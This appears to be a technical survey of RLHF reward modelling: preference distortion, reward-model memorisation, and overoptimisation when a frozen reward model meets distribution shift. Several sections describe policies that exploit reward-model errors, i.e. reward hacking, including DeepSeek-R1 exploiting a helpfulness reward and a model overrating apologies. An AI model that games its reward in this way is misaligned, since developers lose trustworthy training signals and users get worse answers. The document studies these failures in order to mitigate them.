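Long solutions can also differ so much in quality that raters almost always agree on which is better. The Bradley–Terry model predicts about one vote in 22,000 for the worse solution when the score gap is 10, and about one in 160,000 when the gap is 12. A developer would need an enormous number of votes to distinguish the two gaps.

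The guarantee from Wang and colleagues has the same weakness. Their bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve over the possible score gaps. If each step can add up to 1 to the score, 1/α² is about 23,000 for a five-step solution and 2 × 10¹⁷ for a 20-step one. The bound is an upper limit, so fewer comparisons may be enough, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a better analysis would lower it.

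Most datasets also have only one comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. A reward model can still pool information from similar pairs, but it then depends more heavily on the assumed curve. A vote can also be nearly unanimous about something unimportant, as the earlier example of layout and validity showed.

When raters have different utilities, some loss remains even with unlimited noisy votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model and supplies one comparison. Every method then has a worst-case distortion of at least

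(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β measures how closely raters' choices follow their utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. For β = 5, the bound is about 2.5. Unlike the bound for error-free comparisons, it doesn't grow with the number of alternatives. It does grow with β, so more consistent raters can make the worst case worse. RLHF can have about twice this distortion for large β, and far more once there is a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point.

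### Adding numerical ratings

Developers usually don't ask raters how much better one answer is, because people often find comparisons easier and make them more reliably, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A common compromise is to offer grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a way to train on such grades by learning how large a reward gap each one represents. But a rater may call one proof "much better" for its layout and another "much better" for its validity, and the grades don't show which difference matters more.

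Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small number of numerical ratings would remove most of the loss. They rely on a theorem about elections from *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019). If each voter ranks m candidates and also answers roughly log² m questions about how much they value particular ones, the distortion stays below a constant however many candidates there are. The method searches each voter's ranking for the points where the value falls below certain fractions of the top candidate's value. Each answer only needs to be within a constant factor of the truth.

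The number of ratings is small only relative to a very large number of strategies. The theorem counts ratings per voter, which corresponds to ratings per query in the analogy with post-training. With 100 strategies, (log₂ 100)² is about 44, before the constant factor that the theorem allows. With ten strategies, it is about 11, which is more than the ten ratings needed to rate them all.

Collecting fewer ratings still helps. Amanatidis and colleagues show that having each voter rate only their top λ candidates limits the distortion to 1 + (m − 1)/λ. In the three-query example, if the developer already knows that the best strategy on each query is worth 1 and the worst 0, rating only the middle one would show that C has the highest total.

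Whitfill and Slocum tested numerical ratings with real annotators. Five labelers compared answers to more than 25,000 chat prompts and said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. No money changed hands. The labelers reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than making an ordinary comparison. The reward is then fitted so that the score gap matches the stated payment w, by minimising

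(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)²

In one test, labelers chose between two hypothetical models that differed on only three prompts. A method that used the payments favoured the labelers' preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for direct preference optimisation, which used only the comparisons.

The gains from training an actual language model were less clear. On held-out pairs, the model trained with payments favoured the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the model trained without them. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on payments did better where the answers differed in substance and worse where they differed in style. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a set of difficult prompts rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a large relative gain but still a low score.

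All these labels came from chat data, so they don't show whether raters could sensibly price an invalid step in a long proof. A rater who missed the step wouldn't pay anything to fix it.

When problems have definite answers, solutions can be rated more simply, with 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. These numbers mean the same thing on every problem, so averaging them shows which strategy solves the most problems without inferring the size of preferences from votes. Verifiable rewards therefore avoid this loss, although they still don't locate the error in a wrong solution.

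Comparisons can achieve the same result if the developer cares only about correctness and raters declare a tie whenever two solutions are both right or both wrong. If every strategy ties on a problem, the choice between them doesn't matter. Otherwise, the comparisons show exactly which strategies succeeded. Zhao and colleagues recommend ties for this reason but note that ties work only when a coarse standard of success is enough.

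### From the worst case to practice

The theorems rule out a guarantee by showing that some objective would cause a large loss, but they don't show that the objectives developers care about are like that. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) note that real preferences often have a structure that excludes the worst cases. They also calculate exact worst-case distortions for several voting rules with up to five candidates, and find them much lower than the general upper bounds. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) study one such structure, in which utilities are weighted sums of known features, and design methods that minimise distortion for a particular set of votes.

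Ebadian and colleagues also prove that, when each voter's utilities add up to 1, there is always a worst case in which each voter values their top few choices equally and the rest at zero. This makes the risks in the three-query example easy to calculate. If the utilities on each query add up to 1, always using strategy A gives a distortion of at most 2.5. Always using B could give 7, and the distortion from always using C has no limit, because C might be worthless on every query. A is the safest of the three, so RLHF's choice is reasonable when only the rankings are known.

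Reasoning tasks also have this form, since some strategies solve a problem and the rest fail. A strict ranking of strategies doesn't show where the successes end and the failures begin. The worst case is therefore less artificial for mathematics than it may be for ordinary elections, at least when raters have to rank equally correct solutions.

How much a trained model loses also depends on how well it distinguishes queries. A model that recognises hard problems can backtrack on those and answer the others directly, so it has less need for a compromise. Zhao and colleagues don't measure the distortion of any trained model.

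The closest test is a simulation by Whitfill and Slocum, who used an existing reward model to score a large set of chat and reasoning answers. They trained one policy on which answer scored higher and another on the size of the difference. The second policy's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the first did after more than 14,000. Human error can't explain the gap, because the same reward model produced both sets of labels. But that model also scored the final answers, so the gap measures how much better the second policy learned what the model scores highly and may not reflect better reasoning.

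## What reward models memorise from one preference dataset

A reward model is useful only if what it learns from labelled pairs also holds for unlabelled answers. It may instead memorise its training pairs or learn patterns specific to the dataset, such as the style of the chatbot that the labellers liked best. These faults arise during the reward model's own training, before any policy trains on its scores, so freezing the model doesn't cause them. They come partly from the data, which reflects particular people, prompts and chatbots, and partly from the loss used to turn labels into scores.

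### Measuring memorisation

High accuracy on training pairs doesn't prove memorisation, because a model that has learned a sound general rule will also rank those pairs correctly. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separate the two with a measure called *counterfactual memorisation*. For each preference pair, they compare reward models that trained on the pair with similar models that didn't:

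memorisation = (average probability of the user's choice, pair in training) − (average probability of the user's choice, pair held out)

If the first average is 0.95 and the second is 0.90, memorisation is only 0.05, because the models would have ranked the pair correctly anyway. If the second average is 0.40 instead, memorisation is 0.55, and the models got the pair right only because they had seen its label.

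Verhoeven and colleagues studied two datasets of chatbot conversations. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated answers from 21 chatbots on a scale of 1 to 100, which gives about 57,900 pairs. In the part of Community Alignment that they used, about 770 people in India and the United States picked the best of four answers, all written by one Llama model. That gives about 137,000 pairs.

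For each dataset, 25 reward models were trained from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each person's preference pairs were included in 20 of the training sets and left out of the other five. Splitting the data by person stopped the models from learning a held-out person's tastes from that person's other votes. A smaller experiment with a three-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but leading reward models are larger still.

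The researchers deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although one was enough. The models correctly ranked 65% of unseen PRISM pairs and 72% of unseen Community Alignment pairs after one pass, but only 63% and 69% after three. Even with the extra training, strongly memorised pairs were rare, and the models ranked most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them.

### What the models memorised

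To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled each answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' information about users and chatbots, then trained a small network to predict how well the reward models did on each pair. The table shows each feature group's average contribution to those predictions. The numbers have no natural unit, so only their relative size matters.

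| Feature group | PRISM, seen pairs | PRISM, unseen pairs | Community, seen pairs | Community, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which chatbot wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | One chatbot only | One chatbot only |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

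The reward models became very confident about clear-cut pairs in their training data, but the strength of a preference made little difference to how well they judged new pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because an ideal reward model would use general rules for clear cases and memorise only close ones.

The experimental design may exaggerate this result. For PRISM, the training loss included the strength of each user's preference, which built in some link between strength and performance on seen pairs. For Community Alignment, the researchers estimated strength from different users' votes on the same answers. A reward model gives identical answers identical scores, so it can't fit both sides of a divided vote however long it trains. A subtle error also need not produce a weak preference, because someone who finds the one false step in an otherwise sound proof may strongly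 reject the proof.

The second finding is that reward models pick up accidents of how each dataset was built. In PRISM, the most important feature was which chatbot had written each answer. Nobody gave the reward models this information, so they must have inferred it from style. When a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular chatbot, the models did moderately worse on seen pairs and much worse on unseen ones, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions. Favouring popular chatbots is often reasonable because their answers tend to be better, but it fails when a strong chatbot makes a mistake, which a reward model for reasoning has to catch.

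In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for users who had no education beyond secondary school. Their English and topics resembled everyone else's, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised a trait of this group. Because the second wave consisted almost entirely of less-educated people, the data can't separate the effect of recruitment from a real difference in preferences.

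Third, the models relied more on length and compliance when a pair was new. They tended to rank an unseen pair correctly if the user had preferred the longer or more compliant answer. They had to memorise the cases where the user preferred a short answer or a refusal, and in some of the most heavily memorised pairs the winning answer was a single word. Memorised exceptions don't help with new answers, so the models fall back on favouring the longer or more compliant one.

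A short correct proof paired with a long wrong one would be an exception of this kind. This is an inference, because both datasets consist of general conversation and none of the 84 features measures correctness. The features explain only 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment, and the analysis is correlational.

### Why training widens easy gaps

The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why a model would become more confident about pairs it already ranks correctly. When the chosen answer scores d higher than the rejected one, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), which shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero.

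Suppose a reward model ranks 90 of 100 training pairs correctly, each with a score gap of 2, and the other 10 wrongly, each with a gap of −0.5. The table compares two ways of changing the scores.

| Change | Total loss | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 90 |
| Correct the ten mistakes, giving each a gap of 0.5 | 16.2 | 100 |
| Double every score | 14.8 | 90 |

Doubling every score lowers the loss more than correcting every mistake, even though it leaves the rankings unchanged. Real training can do both at once, and developers often add a penalty that limits the size of the scores. The same incentive exists when a model is trained to classify solutions as right or wrong with the usual logistic loss, because becoming more confident about cases it already gets right also lowers that loss.

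Individually, a misranked pair still has more influence than an easy one. In the example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.62 for each mistake and 0.12 for each correct pair. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can reverse, because the size of the update also depends on how far apart the two answers are in the model's internal representation. When two solutions differ by a single false step, their representations are close together and their effects on the model nearly cancel. If the answers in an easy pair were six times as far apart as those in a misranked pair, the easy pair would produce the larger update, at roughly 0.12 × 6 = 0.72 against 0.62.

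Xie and colleagues measured these updates on RewardBench's chat, safety and reasoning sections. Reasoning pairs had the closest representations and produced the smallest updates. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends, on theoretical grounds, comparing answers of similar quality, because the estimated score gap becomes unstable when one answer is almost certain to win.

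### What preference datasets contain

Preference labels come mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated people, according to Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She adds that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of human judgments. PRISM was designed to include a diverse group, yet about 65% of its participants were white and 58% lived in North America or northern Europe.

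For reasoning, the choice of prompts probably matters more than where the labelers live. About 31% of PRISM's pairs come from conversations where users were asked to discuss their values, and another 30% from conversations about controversial subjects. Votes on Chatbot Arena lean towards technical subjects. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) classifies 27.4% of the votes as engineering and technology, 17.5% as arts and humanities, and 3.5% as health. These figures don't measure how much of the data involves extended reasoning, because a topic label doesn't show how many steps an answer required.

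Chatbot Arena also includes many weak models alongside strong ones, which the same analysis suggests is partly why clarity and accuracy stand out so strongly in its votes. A reward model trained on choices between clear and muddled answers learns little about how to compare two polished solutions.

### From chat preferences to mathematics and code

If narrow data were the main problem, reward models trained on broad discussion should do better than those trained on a single subject. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a test. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model separately on votes from different internet forums, using 800,000 pairs from each of the main ones. They tested the resulting reward models on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and on five sets of questions with checkable answers. Guessing would score 50% on both.

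| Source of votes | RM-Bench | Checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.9% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Stack Exchange, all subjects | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 75.0% | 62.0% |

Quora and Reddit cover many subjects but did worst. The mathematics forum did about as well as all of Stack Exchange and predicted general chat preferences equally well. What voters reward may therefore matter more than how many subjects they discuss, and people on a mathematics forum have good reason to vote for correct answers. *CodeScaler* (2026) provides similar evidence, since its reward model trained only on code but scored 79.9% on RM-Bench mathematics, against 75.0% for a general-purpose Skywork model.

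Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2. A seven-billion-parameter model chose the correct solution in 71.0% of pairs from competition mathematics problems. A 72-billion-parameter model did so in 69.9%, so extra capacity didn't make up for what the data lacked. The larger model reached 79.4% when trained on RLHFlow, a collection of 800,000 pairs. These figures include a statistical adjustment for style, which probably makes the models look less dependent on style than they are.

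The best evidence that chat preferences can support reasoning comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of training a four-billion-parameter policy model. One version was trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking its final answers. The other was trained on 5,000 chat prompts, with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference reward model. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the checker and to 79.2% with the reward model. The checker had a clearer advantage on the harder AIME competition (14.3% against 11.7%) and on one of two programming tests (61.1% against 56.4%).

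Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from millions of filtered pairs, so this result doesn't show that a narrow preference dataset is enough. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may encode some aspects of correctness. Much of the improvement also seems not to depend on whether the reward matches the task. Training with the mathematics checker raised the score on the other programming test by 24.4 points, although the training problems contained almost no programming.

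There is still little direct evidence on long reasoning. Yin and colleagues limited training answers to 3,072 tokens, and the mathematics tests in both studies score solutions by their final answers. Neither study shows whether a reward model trained on chat preferences can find an invalid step in a long proof.

### Weakening the shortcuts

The easiest remedy is to stop training earlier. In Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments, stopping after one pass instead of three would have avoided losing two to three percentage points of accuracy on unseen pairs.

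Developers can also give less weight to pairs that encourage shortcuts. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the winning answer in each pair to remove features such as formatting and wordiness while keeping its content. If the rewrite sharply changes the score gap between the two answers or reverses their ranking, the pair counts for less in that training step. The weights need updating during training, because when the researchers calculated them just once, beforehand, the reward model did worse than one trained in the ordinary way.

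Xie and colleagues instead adjust for the distance between answers, so that pairs of dissimilar answers no longer outweigh pairs of similar ones. Their method raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section by 3 to 8 points in four experiments. On two harder tests, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, one of their reward models gained 4.1 points and only 1.1 points, respectively.

A third approach is to train on a much larger set of votes first. Wang and colleagues trained models on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, then fine-tuned them on HelpSteer2. Early in the Stack Exchange training, their reward model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the winning answer was longer and only 57% when it was shorter. As this training continued, accuracy rose slowly on pairs with a shorter winner and stayed about the same on the others.

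RM-Bench allows a rough comparison of the three methods. The tests differ in their details, so the change within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Method | Size of reward model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on shortcut pairs (Liu and colleagues) | 4 billion | 67.3% to 69.2% | 62.6% to 63.4% |
| Less weight on shortcut pairs (Liu and colleagues) | 8 billion | 69.8% to 71.0% | 60.8% to 62.6% |
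| Adjustment for distance (Xie and colleagues) | 2–3 billion | 54.0% to 55.8% | 50.2% to 50.1% |
| Stack Exchange votes first (Wang and colleagues) | 7 billion | 70.7% to 76.0% | 57.7% to 61.0% |
| Stack Exchange votes first (Wang and colleagues) | 72 billion | 72.8% to 77.7% | 60.8% to 69.3% |

Liu and colleagues' method had a larger effect where style favoured the wrong answer. Across all subjects, it raised the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0%. The model no longer favoured the more elaborate wrong answer, but it still did no better than guessing.

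The extra forum votes helped most when the later dataset was small. With the 800,000 RLHFlow pairs, they lowered the largest model's mathematics score from 87.8% to 86.2%. They also helped only models that were already capable. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same Stack Exchange votes failed to generalise to any of the tests with checkable answers.

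## How a frozen reward model fails as the policy changes

Most reward model benchmarks use a fixed set of answers. In RLHF the answers keep changing, because each training step alters the policy that writes them. The reward model must then score answers that differ from those it was trained on, a problem called *distribution shift*. Its errors may come from the labels, the pairwise format or its limited capacity, but freezing it leaves those errors in place while the policy trains on them. The same can happen with a frozen reward model trained on correctness.

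### How training finds the errors

The failure develops in four steps.

1. Developers fit the reward model to pairs of answers, often from the starting policy, and it becomes fairly accurate on similar answers.
2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of them score well because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them.
3. The policy's answers move away from those in the original pairs, where the reward model is less reliable.
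4. Nobody labels the new answers, so the overrated ones keep their high scores and training makes them even more common.

Selection can exploit a reward model's errors even if the policy doesn't recognise them. Suppose one solution in 100 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates so much that any solution with it outscores every solution without it. This error would lower accuracy on random pairs by at most two percentage points. But about 63% of random batches of 100 solutions would contain at least one with the phrase, and best-of-100 selection would return one of those. Reinforcement learning would then make the phrase more common in the next batch. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

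Good accuracy on familiar answers is weak evidence of how a reward model will score unfamiliar ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models on the same summary comparisons, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. At the largest size, their accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs ranked different summaries first out of 16 more than half the time. As a policy was trained against one of the models, the models' rankings of its summaries diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

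### The laws of overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured "true" quality with the original model.

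Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward, R, closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) In both cases, true reward rises and then falls, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

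The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N. True reward peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d = 2 corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers, about 400 times as many, raises d to 3.16 but reduces the gain to 0.66. For reinforcement learning, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. True reward then peaks at d = exp(1.5), or 4.48, with a gain of 1.79. If training continues to d = 12.2, the whole gain disappears.

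Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward declined more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

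The researchers attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. On these answers, the model's shortcuts, such as favouring longer answers, can stop working. Ordinary random noise in the scores would reduce the gain but not normally reverse it.

The law for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of how much gain developers lose by freezing the reward model. If they split training into k equal stages with a new reward model for each, and α and β don't change, the gain rises by βd log k. In the example, using two stages instead of one would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to about 3.0. This is probably optimistic, because shorter stages depend more on the part of the curve near d = 0. There the formula's slope grows without limit, which Gao and colleagues consider unrealistic. They expect the estimate to fail when the stages become too short.

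The experiment used a large reward model as the standard of truth and measured how far a small one departed from it. It therefore couldn't detect mistakes that people make, such as accepting a persuasive but invalid proof.

### Later tests of the laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct preference optimisation and similar methods overoptimise even though they don't use a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

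Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where answers have independent, normally distributed qualities, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow in line with log M. If it grows more slowly, the developer wastes data, and if it grows faster, the policy risks overoptimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so a thousand times as much data supports twice the KL divergence and only about 41% more gain.

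To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. A formula based on √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. One based on log M fitted nearly as well, so the exact form remains uncertain. The test used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

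### Why more labels may not be enough

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that collecting more preference pairs before training can fail to solve the problem, even with unlimited labels. Their argument applies when the reward model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. The settings that best approximate those preferences on the starting policy's answers may approximate them poorly on later answers. Statisticians call this problem *covariate shift* under misspecification.

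Suppose the true quality of a solution with x steps is x − x²/40, so extra steps improve a solution up to 20 steps and worsen it after that. Suppose also that the reward model can only learn a straight line. The starting policy writes solutions of about five steps, where each extra step adds about 0.75 to the true quality, so the reward model learns to add 0.75 per step. More labels on short solutions would only make that estimate more precise. The policy then learns to write 40-step solutions, which score 30 but have a true quality of 0. A line fitted to solutions of about 30 steps would have sloped downwards.

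Ackermann and colleagues propose refitting the reward model to the original pairs, with more weight on those that the current policy would be likely to produce. In theory, a pair of answers A and B to a prompt x gets the weight

w = [ π(A|x) × π(B|x) ] / [ π₀(A|x) × π₀(B|x) ]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. If both answers have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. The method needs no new answers or labels. Recalculating the weights after every update would take too much computing, so the researchers did it after every 100,000 training samples.

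They tested the method on summaries and short chat answers, again using a larger reward model in place of people. The table shows how often that model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
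| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Reweighting may explain only a small part of these gains. At each stage, the method also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment had standard deviations of two to three points.

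The weighting was also very mild. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which shrinks a ratio of a million to one to about 1.014 to one. The theory explains well how a frozen reward model can fail, but the experiments are weaker evidence that reweighting the old pairs corrects the failure.

### When a good benchmark score doesn't produce a good policy

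If distribution shift matters, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set should be an unreliable predictor of how well it trains a policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality.

In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Direct preference optimisation had brought a comparable model to 60.3. With reward models that suited the policy, PPO training reached about the same level whether the reward model scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark, so a higher score made little difference above a fairly low threshold.

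The policy's performance dropped significantly when the reward model didn't match it. Some mismatched reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same base model. Others were trained on preference data with different prompts from those in PPO training. Some of these mismatched models had top scores on RewardBench 2 but often failed to improve the policy. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap.

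Benchmark scores were a much better guide to best-of-16 selection than to PPO. Across 113 reward models, they had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. Those answers came from the same starting policy, and best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence of less than 2 from it. Distribution shift would produce this contrast, since PPO moves the policy away from its starting point and best-of-N selection does not, but Malik and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

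A policy can also learn slowly from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low *reward variance*, which measures how much the scores differ among the answers a policy is likely to give. If three solutions score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking may be perfect, but each score is so close to the average that the policy has little to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

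The experiments tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. The trained reward models differed in the share of their preference pairs that came from the starting policy. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. The experiments also included a version of the true reward with its scores compressed but their order unchanged.

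| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one imperfect model worked better than the true reward. The advantage was temporary, because an imperfect reward model's benefit levels off sooner with longer training and may reverse. The reward models trained mainly on other models' answers did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's own answers. They were poor training signals and tended to cause overoptimisation.

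Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A frozen reward model that clearly separates a policy's early answers may therefore score the policy's later answers almost equally. Correctness rewards can also have low variance. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has variance p(1 − p), which approaches zero when the problem is far too hard or easy for the policy.

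A reward model that writes out its reasoning can be more accurate and still train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies with frozen judges that compared two new stories from the current policy at each step. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately, but the policies they trained reached lower peak quality in seven of eight matched settings.

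The comparison between immediate and reasoning judges is uncertain because the two kinds were trained differently, and the reference model that rated the policies also answered immediately. A different model preferred the policies trained by immediate judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. A comparison between two versions of the same reasoning judge is easier to interpret. The earlier version was less accurate (79.2% against 82.3%) but trained a better policy. The reference model also rated one policy highly even though 94% of its stories began with the same line.

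### Longer solutions and new strategies

Most of this evidence comes from summaries, chat and fiction. Long reasoning should make distribution shift worse, because reinforcement learning can change how a policy solves problems as well as how it words its answers. The policy may learn to write much longer solutions, check its work or abandon a failed approach. If the original pairs contain only short, direct solutions, the reward model hasn't been trained to judge whether a 200-step solution that changes direction twice is sound.

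Reweighting can't fill that gap, since it only changes how much each existing pair counts. It also becomes less stable as solutions get longer. If each of 20 steps is 1.5 times as likely under the new policy, the whole solution is more than 3,000 times as likely, so a few pairs could dominate training.

Length also makes the KL penalty harder to set, because KL divergence adds up over the tokens in an answer. A divergence of 0.01 per token totals about 0.5 over a 48-token summary but 328 over a 32,768-token solution. A limit of 20 for the whole answer, close to the peak in the reinforcement learning example, would allow the long solution only about 0.0006 per token. A strict limit may therefore prevent the policy from learning to reason differently, while a loose one lets it move far from the reward model's training data.

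Some direct evidence comes from reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the policy became worse at complex reasoning when it exploited the helpfulness reward model. In the *Cooper* experiments on mathematics, training against a frozen scorer collapsed even though the scorer had learned to judge correctness.

### The case for freezing

A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score throughout training, so the policy has a stable target and developers can compare different stages directly. Replacing the reward model disrupts PPO. Ackermann and colleagues had to restart PPO's score-predicting network at every stage. They got worse results when they retrained the reward model more often than every 100,000 samples, and they think this was because the network was inaccurate after each restart.

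Developers can also limit how far the policy moves. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a well-tuned KL penalty kept policies close to the starting model. Rewarding varied answers instead of penalising distance led to severe overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. But a KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping, and policies at the same distance from the starting model had the same true reward with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

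An *ensemble* of several reward models offers more protection because different models may make different mistakes. Suppose five models give a flawed solution scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.3, 1.9 and 2.0, and all five give a sound solution 1.5. The flawed solution has the higher average, 1.6, but it ranks below the sound one if the developer uses the lowest score, 0.3, or subtracts half the variance from the average, which gives 1.39.

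*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both rules with five reward models, with 25% of the training labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. Each rule prevented overoptimisation in best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers. To prevent it in PPO, both rules also needed a small KL penalty weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's final quality.

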